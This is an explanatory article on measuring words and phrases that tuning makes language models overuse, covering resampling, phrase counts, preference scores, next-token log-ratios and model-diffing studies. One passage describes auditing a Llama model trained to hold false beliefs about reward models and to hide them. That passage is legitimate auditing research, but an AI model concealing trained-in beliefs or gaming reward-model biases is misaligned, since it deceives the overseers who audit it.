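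Responses to the same prompt aren't independent. Ten answers to a question about weaving may all contain "tapestry", which is closer to one observation than ten. Wu and colleagues therefore advise resampling prompts rather than individual answers. A program draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It then recalculates the difference between the models from all the answers to those prompts. After several thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on which prompts the reviewer happened to choose. Confirming a one-in-a-million result this way would take millions of rounds, so it makes sense to use this method only on a shortlist of words and phrases.

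### Reading the words in context

A ranked list doesn't separate faults from legitimate uses. In OpenAI's investigation, most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. The usual next step is a concordance, a list of every use of a word with a few words on either side.

*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), a study of student reports from before and after the arrival of language models, shows "underscore" with four words of context on each side. Context matters even more for ordinary verbs like "offer" and "provide", which would not look suspicious alone on a list. Students now use these verbs more often in promotional phrases such as "provide valuable insights into".

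Wu and colleagues propose using this reading for a second measurement, the share of responses with at least one use that a reader judges unnecessary or inappropriate. Suppose a word appears in 300 of 10,000 responses, and a reviewer reads 100 of the 300 and finds an unwarranted use in 60. The word's prevalence is 3%, and its estimated unwarranted prevalence is 1.8%. The program leaves only 100 short passages to read, but the unwarranted prevalence, which is the figure that matters, still depends on the judgment of a person or of an LLM judge whose labels a person has checked.

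### Phrases, and comparison with human writing

Many tics are phrases made of unremarkable words. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) counted phrases as well as words, and compared models with human writing instead of an earlier checkpoint. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. They removed stop words before counting sequences of two and three words, so "voice barely above a whisper" became "voice barely whisper". They then divided each pattern's frequency in the model's text by its frequency in human text.

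In stories by Google's gemma-3-12b, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent as in human writing, and "voice trembling slightly" was 731 times as frequent. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent.

Ratios this large need care because they depend heavily on how rare a pattern is in the human text. A name that people almost never use can get an enormous ratio even if the model's use of it is fairly modest. The ratios also depend on the choice of human text. For phrases, Paech and colleagues used Reddit stories and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts. For single words, they used wordfreq, a software library that also draws on news, Wikipedia and social media. "Stammered" had a ratio of 2,043, but human fiction would probably seem to overuse it too, since encyclopedias rarely use the word.

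A pattern had to turn up in responses to at least three prompts to be counted, which kept one story's vocabulary off the list. A model's profile consists of the 120 words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases it overuses most. Of 67 models, 98.5% had "flickered" among their 120 words and 68.7% had "voice barely whisper" among their three-word phrases. Paech's openly available *Slop Forensics Toolkit* generates the outputs, builds such profiles and groups models by how similar their profiles are.

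Developers can use the same lists to remove the patterns. Paech and colleagues wrote a sampler that checks the text as the model produces it. When a banned pattern appears, the sampler returns to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It completely suppressed a list of 8,000 patterns, but it reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000.

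They also fine-tuned gemma-3-12b to avoid the patterns, which reduced them by 83–92% and left its writing-quality score close to the original 67.8. A standard preference-training method reduced them by 80–82% but lowered the score to between 54.6 and 63.0. Their software runs a second round by default to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban. For the same reason, a developer who has trained away an overused phrase should repeat the comparison on the new model.

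Comparing a tuned model with human text reveals different habits than comparing it with a reference model. Suppose people use "tapestry" twice per million words, the reference model 40 times and the tuned model 42 times. The comparison with human text shows a 21-fold excess, but the comparison with the reference model shows almost none, because the habit predates the latest training. Now suppose people use "gremlin" ten times per million words, the reference model once and the tuned model nine times. The tuned model's rate is close to the human rate, but it has risen ninefold from the reference model's, and whatever caused the rise may still be present in the next training run.

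A reference model also helps to locate the cause. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* reports that one stock four-word expression is common in instruction-tuned models from several companies but rare or absent in base models, which points to something in instruction tuning. A comparison with human writing alone would have shown only that the expression was overused. The paper suggests that developers train their models on text written by other companies' models, and that their models pick up stock expressions from it.

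Human baselines are also getting harder to maintain. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports that the creator of wordfreq has stopped updating it because of that pollution. The existing version remains available, but words that people have taken up since its last update will look like tics. A reference model doesn't go out of date in this way, because developers can generate new text from a saved checkpoint.

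### What a fixed word list misses

It takes less work to skip the comparison and check text against a list of known tics. Tramel, who developed a program that does this, describes it in *Slop Guard*. The first version listed about 80 words and 50 phrases typical of language models and had some rules about structure and rhythm. It started from a score of 100 and subtracted two points for each listed word and three for each phrase.

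Tramel wrote a blog post with the help of an AI agent and ran it through the program, which gave it a score of 100 and reported no violations. Then a reader told him the prose was repetitive. The post contained "keywords, not questions" and "terms, not questions", clipped verdicts such as "Useful, but incremental", and many explanations introduced by a colon. None of these contained a listed word, and each would have been fine on its own.

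Tramel added rules for the contrasts and the clipped verdicts, and made the penalty grow when a construction is repeated, so that the third contrast in a text now carries six times the penalty of the first. He set the scoring so that the faulty post would score about 50 and seven essays by well-known technical writers, all published before 2020, would score above 80. The post now gets 45. Five of the essays score between 81 and 91, but one gets 63, and a 1986 lecture by the mathematician Richard Hamming gets 39. Tramel attributes Hamming's score to the lecture's length and natural speech patterns. The post's score is weak evidence that the program would catch other unfamiliar habits, because he adjusted the rules until it caught the one in this post.

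Fixed lists also go out of date quickly. Fewer than half of the habits Druck found across two recent OpenAI models were common to both, so a list made for one would miss much of what is odd about the other. Fast Company Middle East describes the same problem in tools for ordinary writers. One popular highlighter of AI clichés isn't designed to keep up with new models, while the developer of a rival tool built it to keep reassessing its list. Tramel has considered using his score as a reward in training, but says it is an open question whether models would then replace the listed patterns with others.

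Comparing counts with a reference model's could have flagged the contrasts in Tramel's post, such as "keywords, not questions", without a rule written in advance, but only if the program kept punctuation and stop words. The nouns change from one contrast to the next, so no full phrase becomes common, but a comma followed by "not" does. *Antislop* leaves stop words out of its phrase counts, so it needed a separate search pattern to measure "It's not X, it's Y", which some models use 6.3 times as often as people do.

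Other faults have little or no effect on word counts. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that when people judged AI-sounding text, standard text metrics failed to capture their preferences on relevance, coherence and fluency. Capable reasoning models couldn't reliably identify the bad passages either. If a tuned model starts padding its answers with irrelevant but varied sentences, the change could go undetected by every count described here, though a person would probably notice it after reading three answers.

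## Comparing tuned, base and human text across six model families

Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, combine comparisons with human writing and with a reference model into one score per word, the Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS). A program can compute it for every word in a collection, so no one has to choose suspect words in advance.

### Three continuations of the same abstract

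Ming and colleagues sampled 42,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The abstracts date from 2012 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They cut each abstract in half at a sentence boundary, used the first half as a prompt and kept the second half as the human continuation. The base model and the instruct model (the version tuned to follow instructions) from each of six families then continued the same prompts. The families were Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5, in sizes from four to eight billion parameters.

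The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This makes the experiment repeatable but can distort small changes. If training raises the probability of "crucial" from 49% to 51% where "important" is the only alternative, greedy text goes from never using "crucial" there to always using it. A word that is often the second choice may never appear, although users chatting with the model at an ordinary temperature would see it regularly.

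GPT-4o-mini then cleaned all the texts by deleting repetitive text, passages in the first or second person, and chatbot remarks such as "Certainly, here is …". A tagger reduced words to dictionary forms and labelled parts of speech, so "delves" and "delved" both count as the verb "delve".

Ming and colleagues measure windowed prevalence, the share of fixed-length stretches of text, or windows, that contain a word at least once. A continuation of 150 tokens has 101 possible windows of 50 tokens. They take four of these, at the same relative positions in the human, base and instruct continuations, and drop the abstract if any of the three continuations is too short. A word that appears in one of the four windows counts as 0.25 for that abstract, however often the window repeats it.

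### The formula

If H, B and I are a word's prevalence in the human, base and instruct text, its score is:

TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human windows, 3% of base windows and 8% of instruct windows. The instruct rate exceeds the human rate by 0.06 and the base rate by 0.05, and the formula takes the smaller difference, 0.05. It then subtracts the 0.01 by which the base rate exceeds the human rate, giving a score of 0.04.

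Taking the smaller difference removes words that the instruct model uses more often than one of the other two sources but not both. The subtraction removes overuse already present before tuning. The table applies the formula to this word and four other invented cases.

| What happened to the word | Human | Base | Instruct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning made it common | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
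| Tuning added to an existing habit | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Tuning brought it close to the human rate | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| An everyday word became a little more common | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| A rare word became 100 times as common | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The second row shows that the formula subtracts the base model's overuse twice, once in the difference between instruct and base and again in the last term. A word can therefore become much more common during tuning and still score zero. The word in the third row more than tripled in frequency but scores below zero, because people use it slightly more than the tuned model does. Both words would interest someone looking for drift, so a reviewer should keep the three prevalences next to the score.

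### What the score picked out

Half of the 20 highest-scoring items across the six families are function words or punctuation. The list starts with "to" (as in "to test"), "these", "this" and the preposition "to", and also contains "for", "into", "a" and the comma. The other half includes "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight", "potential" and "crucial". The top items stayed the same with windows of 40 or 60 tokens and with different random window positions.

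Of the 30 highest-scoring nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, 22 had already appeared in published work on words that language models overuse. This overlap is good evidence that the program can reproduce lists that earlier researchers compiled partly by hand, but weaker evidence that it would find overused words no one had reported, since most of that earlier work also looked at scientific English.

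Ming and colleagues also calculated the root mean square of the scores of all the words in each model's text, then divided the instruct model's result by the base model's. The ratio was above 1 in all six families, from 1.19 for Llama 3.1 to 1.73 for Falcon 3. But the word scores came from the same texts, and a word gets a high score because the instruct model uses it more, so instruct text is expected to contain more high-scoring words. Squaring also removes the minus signs, so a word that tuning made rarer can count as much as one it made more common.

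The prevalence counts can also reveal a pattern spread over many words. Ming and colleagues traced the preferred words' origins and found that tuning mostly shifted models from Germanic words towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance" and "nuanced". They suggest that the models may be moving towards a language of prestige. Llama was an exception overall because, although words of French or Latin origin made up a larger share of its nouns and adverbs, it used fewer nouns and adverbs.

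### How well the score finds tics

Like any ranking by raw difference, the score favours common words, which is a weakness in a detector of tics. A word's score can't exceed its prevalence in the instruct model's text, so a word found in one of every 10,000 windows can score at most 0.0001. In the table above, an everyday word that became about 13% more common than in the base model scores eight times as high as a rare word that became 100 times as common. "Goblin" would have ranked far down such a list even after a steep rise in use.

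Ranking by ratio has the opposite problem. In an earlier study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had Llama 3.2-3B Base and Instruct continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts. "Nuanced" topped their list, with 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 in the instruct model's. But the top 20 also included "radar", "flake" and "theanine", which had all passed a significance test. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and the instruct model kept using the word while the base model didn't. The log-odds z-score avoids the worst of both problems.

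The cleaning step makes sense for studying the wording of abstracts, but it would be a mistake in most reviews of a chat model. It deletes stock openers, offers of further help and repeated passages, which are among the first things a reviewer would want to count. The instruct models were also told to reply only with the continuation and no preface, which would have suppressed many openers before the cleaning. The base models received no instruction, so some of the measured difference may come from the prompt.

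Counting single words can also hide an overused sentence. "These", "finding", "highlight", "potential", "further" and "research" are all in the top 20, and they look like pieces of a stock closing sentence such as "These findings highlight the potential of X, but further research is needed". If so, the model is overusing the whole sentence, and a reviewer could confirm this by reading a few dozen endings. A phrase count like the one in *Antislop* might find it directly.

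The results also come from only one kind of text, biomedical abstracts. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, made a similar three-way comparison for abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They measured how much of each continuation matched word sequences in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five domains, human text matched most and tuned models' text least. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. So tuning also changes style in other kinds of text, but neither measure can be used to identify the words responsible, and a word list made from abstracts may not apply to fiction.

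### Which stage of training is responsible

The Triangulated Preference Shift score compares a base model with a finished instruct model, which has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Despite its name, the score can't separate the effects of the two, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) concludes that tuning doesn't cause the AI style. Mahapatra measured how often 17 models used 24 stylistic features, such as headers, semicolons and "delve into", compared with human-written text, and found no statistically significant difference between the base and instruct models in four pairs. The figures don't support the paper's conclusion. Average overuse rose by 1,194%, 174% and 138% from base to instruct in three pairs and fell by 14% in the fourth. With changes that large, a non-significant result mostly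 shows that the test was too noisy to detect them.

The noise comes largely from features that human writers almost never used. Headers were so rare in the human text that the instruct version of OLMo-1B used them at about 2,097 times the human rate. That one ratio accounts for more than four-fifths of the model's average over all 24 probes. The 1,000 outputs per model also came from only 15 prompts, all asking for expository essays.

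Separating the effects of the training stages requires checkpoints saved between them. Some open models include a checkpoint from after fine-tuning and another from after direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked such checkpoints for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and measured how often they gave the most common answer among 105 models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share was 23% for the base model, 54% after fine-tuning, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. Some of the first increase reflects the model learning to answer questions at all, but the later stages added little.

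Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can hide how a habit changed during training. When Parikh asked the same model to pick any word, about 200 times per checkpoint, the base model never chose "serendipity". The fine-tuned model chose it 14% of the time, the DPO model 7% and the final model 2%. Someone who compared only the base and final models would see a small rise and might blame reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning had reduced the rate.

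Other habits grow in both stages. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, tracked the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in five open model families. It became more frequent after fine-tuning in all five, and again after DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint. In the preference data for those two, the chosen answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than the rejected ones to contain it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that in Tülu 3, an open model, habits learned in fine-tuning grew or shrank in later stages with no clear pattern but generally didn't disappear.

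A developer with access to all the checkpoints can measure each one directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat models in production, describes counting features such as emojis and the phrase "I feel like" after fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. It also describes comparing how often these features appear in chosen and rejected answers, which can reveal a bias in the data before the model learns it.

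### Do raters prefer these words?

If preference training spreads certain words, the people who rate answers should at least slightly prefer text that contains them. Juzek and Ward tested this twice. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they identified 21 words, including "delves" and "underscores", that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. They then had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and asked 201 people in India which they preferred.

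Across 607 usable ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). Half the pairs had "delve" in the first sentence of one version, and in those pairs participants did prefer the version without it. They may already have associated the word with AI. The design also put the words at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had to fit in words like "surpasses" even when they had nothing to do with the paper.

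For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward let the differences arise naturally. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward removed versions that contained any of the 21 well-known words, then scored the rest by counting words that Llama Instruct uses more than Llama Base, giving more weight to larger increases. They chose the 30 pairs of similar length with the largest gaps in score. They recruited 400 people in Global South countries where English is widely used, since companies often hire raters there. They excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks.

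In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs, but its reported z-value of 33.2 compares the result with 0% rather than the 50% expected if people had no preference. The same output implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so the experiment is at best suggestive evidence that people prefer the overused words.

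"Nuanced", the top word on the list, fits the theory especially poorly. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Perhaps participants had learned to recognise it as an AI word. If so, people recruited now can't reliably stand in for the raters who trained earlier models.

A preference of 52.4%, if real, would be small but could matter. In the usual reward-model design, it corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 points. An invented closing line with the same difference spread from 2% of answers to 97%, but here the 0.1 points would be shared among all the words that differ between two abstracts.

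Real preference data provide better evidence. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined four datasets and found that answers containing "rather than" were more likely to win in three of them. The effect was strongest in the two with human raters. The analysis controlled only for length, so those answers may have been better in other ways. All four reward models in the study also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it.

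Peng and colleagues studied cases where the contrast "not X, but Y" was correct but unnecessary. Three of five reward models preferred it to the reordered "Y, not X" in 68–77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Since both versions contain the same contrast, most of these reward models seem to favour the "not X, but Y" phrasing itself.

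### Did the annotators' English pass into the models?

A popular explanation for why models overuse "delve" is that companies hired raters in Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common, and the models picked up their English. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Between the two releases, the data company Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale's services, but has no direct record of who rated the answers.

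Chooi used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare the frequencies of bigrams (pairs of consecutive words) in the models' answers with those in collections of Nigerian and US English. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no bigrams in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
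| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Tuning moved Llama 2 away from both US and Nigerian English, but less from Nigerian English. Chooi nevertheless concludes that tuning moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English, and Llama 3.1 away from it. The changes in the last column are only 0.0033 and −0.0016, and Chooi gives no margin of error. Both base models are also closer to the Nigerian collection than to the US one, which is odd for models that learned mostly from US English. This is probably because the two collections contain different kinds of writing, a limitation that Chooi acknowledges.

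The clearest difference was in contractions. Llama 2's chat model used "it is" and "is not" more often, while Llama 3.1's used "it's" more often. Chooi links Llama 2's uncontracted forms to the formal register of Nigerian English. The difference could also come from a change in Meta's fine-tuning examples between the two generations.

The counts for "delve" are tiny. The Nigerian collection has five uses in about 400,000 words, roughly four times the US rate. In texts of similar length, Llama 2's chat model used it seven times and Llama 3.1's instruct model 12 times, so the model tuned after the Nigerian closure used it more. Juzek and Ward had earlier searched collections of several national varieties of English, most of about a million words, and found no sign that the 21 words are particularly common in any of them. As a cleaner test, Chooi proposes giving identical fine-tuned models preference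 data from raters in different countries and comparing the results.

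## Comparing next-word probabilities on the same text

At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A reviewer can also compare the tuned model with the reference model by feeding both the same text and comparing these probabilities at each position, without waiting for either model to write a particular word. Because the text is the same, this mostly removes the differences in subject and length that distort word counts.

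The comparison also gives each answer its own baseline. If an answer ends with "feel free to ask", the reference model's probabilities show how likely it was to end that answer the same way.

### Log-ratios and KL divergence

If p is the tuned model's probability for a token and q is the reference model's, the token's log-ratio is:

r = ln p(token | text so far) − ln q(token | text so far)

As with the log-odds ratio for word counts, 0 means no difference and 0.69 means a doubling.

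The KL divergence at one position is the average log-ratio of all the tokens v that could come next, weighted by the tuned model's probabilities:

KL = Σ p(v) × ln [p(v) / q(v)]

Suppose both models have read "The crash comes from a little" and only three words can follow. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Reference model | Tuned model | Log-ratio | Tuned probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
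| problem | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.105 | −0.066 |
| bug | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.036 | −0.010 |
| goblin | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.609 | 0.161 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of 0.085. "Goblin" is the only word with a positive value, although the tuned model would write it just one time in ten.

Adding up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response gives the log-ratio for the whole response. The average of this sum over many responses written by the tuned model estimates the KL divergence between the two models, which a KL penalty limits during training.

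### Breaking the total down by word

A training run with a KL penalty already computes these log-ratios for every rollout. Developers normally add them into one total, but a program could also keep a separate sum for each token in the vocabulary.

In 1,000 positions like the one in the example, the tuned model writes "goblin" about 100 times. Each use adds 1.609, for a sum of 161. "Problem" contributes about −66 and "bug" about −10. The total is still 85, but the developer can now see that "goblin" accounts for it.

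As with word counts, sums favour common words and averages favour rare ones, so a reviewer needs to see the sum, the average and the number of uses.

A high log-ratio appears where the two models' predictions diverge, which may not be at the word a reader finds odd. For example, if an answer closes with "I hope this clears things up", the reference model would probably have ended the answer before that line, so the high log-ratio falls on "I". After "I hope this clears", the reference model also gives "things up" a high probability. The list therefore shows "I", a word with thousands of ordinary uses, and the reviewer has to open the passages with the highest log-ratios to find the line. However, the reference model gives "goblin" a higher probability once the word has already appeared, so one answer that repeats a word distorts the sums less than it distorts a raw count.

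No published account of a training run appears to describe using such a list. Developers who train without a KL penalty don't get the log-ratios automatically, but they could still compute them by running a reference model over a small sample of rollouts.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting words

Averaging probabilities also gives a better estimate of how often a model uses a word than counting the word does. If the model had a 10% chance of writing "goblin" at some position but wrote "problem", that position adds nothing to the count, while the average includes the 10%.

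Suppose a word has a 10% chance of appearing at one in every 100 positions and no chance elsewhere, so it appears about once per 1,000 tokens. If the positions are independent, averaging the probabilities gives the same precision as counting with about a tenth as much text. If the word instead has a 90% chance at one in every 900 positions, its rate is the same, but averaging needs only about 10% less text than counting, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the right context occurs. Averaging therefore helps most with words that have a small chance of appearing in many places. "Goblin" is probably such a word, and detecting a change in the rate of such a word by counting can take hundreds of thousands of responses.

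Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, estimated the KL divergence between a small model, GPT-2, and a version of it trained to write positive film reviews. Using the full set of probabilities at each position, instead of only the probability of the token the model wrote, cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. About half as many samples would give the same precision.

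They also state that the full probabilities never do worse than counting. That is true at each position, but it can fail over a whole answer. For example, a model might always write "overall" exactly once, with a 50% chance of writing it at the first of two places and, if it doesn't, a 100% chance at the second. The count is always 1, but the probabilities add up to 0.5 when the word comes early and 1.5 when it comes late, so counting is more precise. Stock phrases that appear once in every answer behave somewhat like this.

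Comparing two models' next-word probabilities on the same text only shows which model would be more likely to use a word in those places. Estimating how often each model uses the word in its own writing requires averaging that model's probabilities over text it wrote.

### Words made of several tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may split "goblin" into "gob" and "lin". The word's probability is then the probability of "gob" multiplied by the probability of "lin" after "gob". If these are 2% and 90%, the probability of "goblin" is 1.8%.

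For a word already in the text, the program has both the probability of its first token, such as "gob", and the probability of what follows that token. Averaging over places where the word could have appeared is harder, because the model's next-token probabilities there cover only "gob", which could also begin "goblet" or "gobble". To get the second probability, the program has to add "gob" after the text at each position and run the model again.

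The end of a word is also a problem, since "goblin" may continue as "goblins". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) derives the correct calculation, including for tokenizers that mark where each word ends. Most reviewers can avoid the problem by ranking tokens and then reading the passages around them.

### A ranked list from unrelated text

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published method, which is applied after training. The method runs a fine-tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The suggested settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, a program finds the 100 tokens whose logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) rose most after fine-tuning. It then lists the tokens that appear most often in these groups of 100. At any one position,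 ranking tokens by the change in logit gives the same order as ranking them by log-ratio.

The list covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that neither model is likely to write at that point in the text. This lets the method detect small differences. For example, a model fine-tuned on cake baking may give "cake" a slightly higher probability than the reference model does, even in a text about taxes. But a word that ranks high on the list won't necessarily appear noticeably more often in the model's writing.

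Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained this version to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, and then to conceal those beliefs. In a single pass, the method listed tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of them, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" ranked eighth.

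But the matching relied on a list of the 52 beliefs. "Math", for instance, counted as a match for the belief that reward models prefer answers reassuring the user that math can be difficult. Few people would guess that belief from the word alone, but a reviewer who saw the word would have a reason to ask the model about math and read the answers.

The choice of text also affects which words the comparison finds. With Spanish and multilingual text, it found names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

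Kocher and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on invented documents about cakes and code comments, and grouped the tokens whose probabilities tended to rise in the same places. One group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which they traced to the headings in the invented documents. They had found a formatting habit without searching for it specifically. Such narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, but a chat model's long and varied training may not. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps in an audit.

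### Most positions barely change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) examined how much tuning changes a model's predictions at each position. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. They then ran the base model on the same answers and recorded where it ranked each token the chat model had chosen.

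The base model also ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions, which Lin and colleagues call unshifted. It ranked the token second or third at 14.5% of positions. It ranked the token lower at the remaining 7.8%, which they call shifted. Two other pairs of models had similarly low shares of shifted positions.

Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which introduced a closing reminder. Words that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about the smallest dog breed, were mostly unshifted. Lin and colleagues also found that the differences shrank as an answer went on. They concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model an assistant's style and that the model's knowledge comes from the base model.

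This is encouraging for anyone looking for tics, but ranks are a crude measure. A token whose probability rises from 35% to 90% counts as unshifted if it was already the base model's first choice. A word that is rarely the chat model's first choice hardly ever appears in the answers, so the study would have missed most uses of "goblin". The shrinking differences can also be explained by the preceding text. Several polite sentences make another one more likely under the base model, so agreement late in an answer doesn't show that the base model would have written such an answer itself.

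In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) had the same two Llama 2 models write their own answers to 434 questions on controversial topics. The chat model's answers were on average 11 times as long as the base model's. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. The chat model's answers to the same question also resembled each other more, with an average word overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the base model.

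Both results can be true because one token can determine much of the text that follows. Suppose the base model has a 90% chance of stopping after the first paragraph and the chat model has a 5% chance. The models differ at only one position in hundreds, but the chat model usually goes on for several more paragraphs. Similarly, a habit of presenting both sides may appear in a token list only as "However", and a reviewer would have to read some answers to recognize it.

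Lake and colleagues partly support the idea that tuning brings out what the base model could already do. The information missing from the chat model's answers was mostly unhelpful. When its prompt included suitable examples and a summary of the chat model's answer, the base model could write answers almost as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's were to each other, though such a summary gives away much of that answer. Both studies made these comparisons on models with about seven billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading chat models.

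### When a few positions decide the answer

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse but Critical* that a small share of changed positions can still matter a lot. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checkable answers. The two versions used different training recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. The test problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

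The study measured the change at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two models from an equal mixture of the two. It can't exceed 0.69, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the results. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, which allows larger updates and has no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

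Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They had one model write an answer but took the next token from the other model wherever the two models' next-token probabilities diverged strongly. The table gives the results for the 2024 competition.

| Swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's tokens in the base model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
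| Base model's tokens in SimpleRL's answers | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO's tokens in the base model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| Base model's tokens in DAPO's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Fewer than 40 tokens per answer were enough to give the base model all of SimpleRL's improvement, and about 30 were enough to remove it. So a low share of shifted positions does not mean that training had only a superficial effect.

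According to a longer version of the paper, most of the substituted tokens were plausible, and a human reader might regard many of them as interchangeable with the originals. The comparison here finds tokens that a person reading samples would miss, although it doesn't explain why one harmless-looking token leads to a right answer and another to a wrong one.

The study also shows that ranking tokens by their number of strongly divergent positions can mislead. "The" ranked among the highest because it is common, although the models barely differed at most of the places where it appeared. A reviewer should therefore also check what share of a token's positions diverge.

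Where the models did diverge, training mostly promoted words that were already likely under the base model. Under DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. Divergence was highest at the start of an answer, where chat models put their stock openers, and rose slightly again at the end, where they put their closing offers.

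Meng and colleagues also tracked the change across saved checkpoints of a smaller model. The change grew throughout training and became increasingly concentrated in a small set of positions. They used the finished model's answers, so they could only make the comparison after training ended, but a developer could make the same comparison during training on recent rollouts.

### Where two Gemini versions disagree most

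Instead of ranking words, a program can rank positions and show a reviewer the places where two models disagree most. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, using the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview version from September 2025. One of the models answered prompts from real chatbot users, and both then assigned probabilities to the answers. Each position received this score:

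score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two models' predictions, which measure how uncertain each model is. With a KL divergence of 3, the score is 7.5 if both entropies are 0.2, but 0.75 if both are 2. The score is therefore higher where both models are confident but predict different words.

Kempf and colleagues sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the positions with the highest scores and asked a language model to describe the differences. Most were in formatting. In one case, all 20 continuations from the preview version put an equation between double dollar signs, which display it on its own line, while all 20 from the stable version used single dollar signs. In another, the preview version wrote headings with "##" every time and the stable version used bold text. The rest were mainly small differences in wording.

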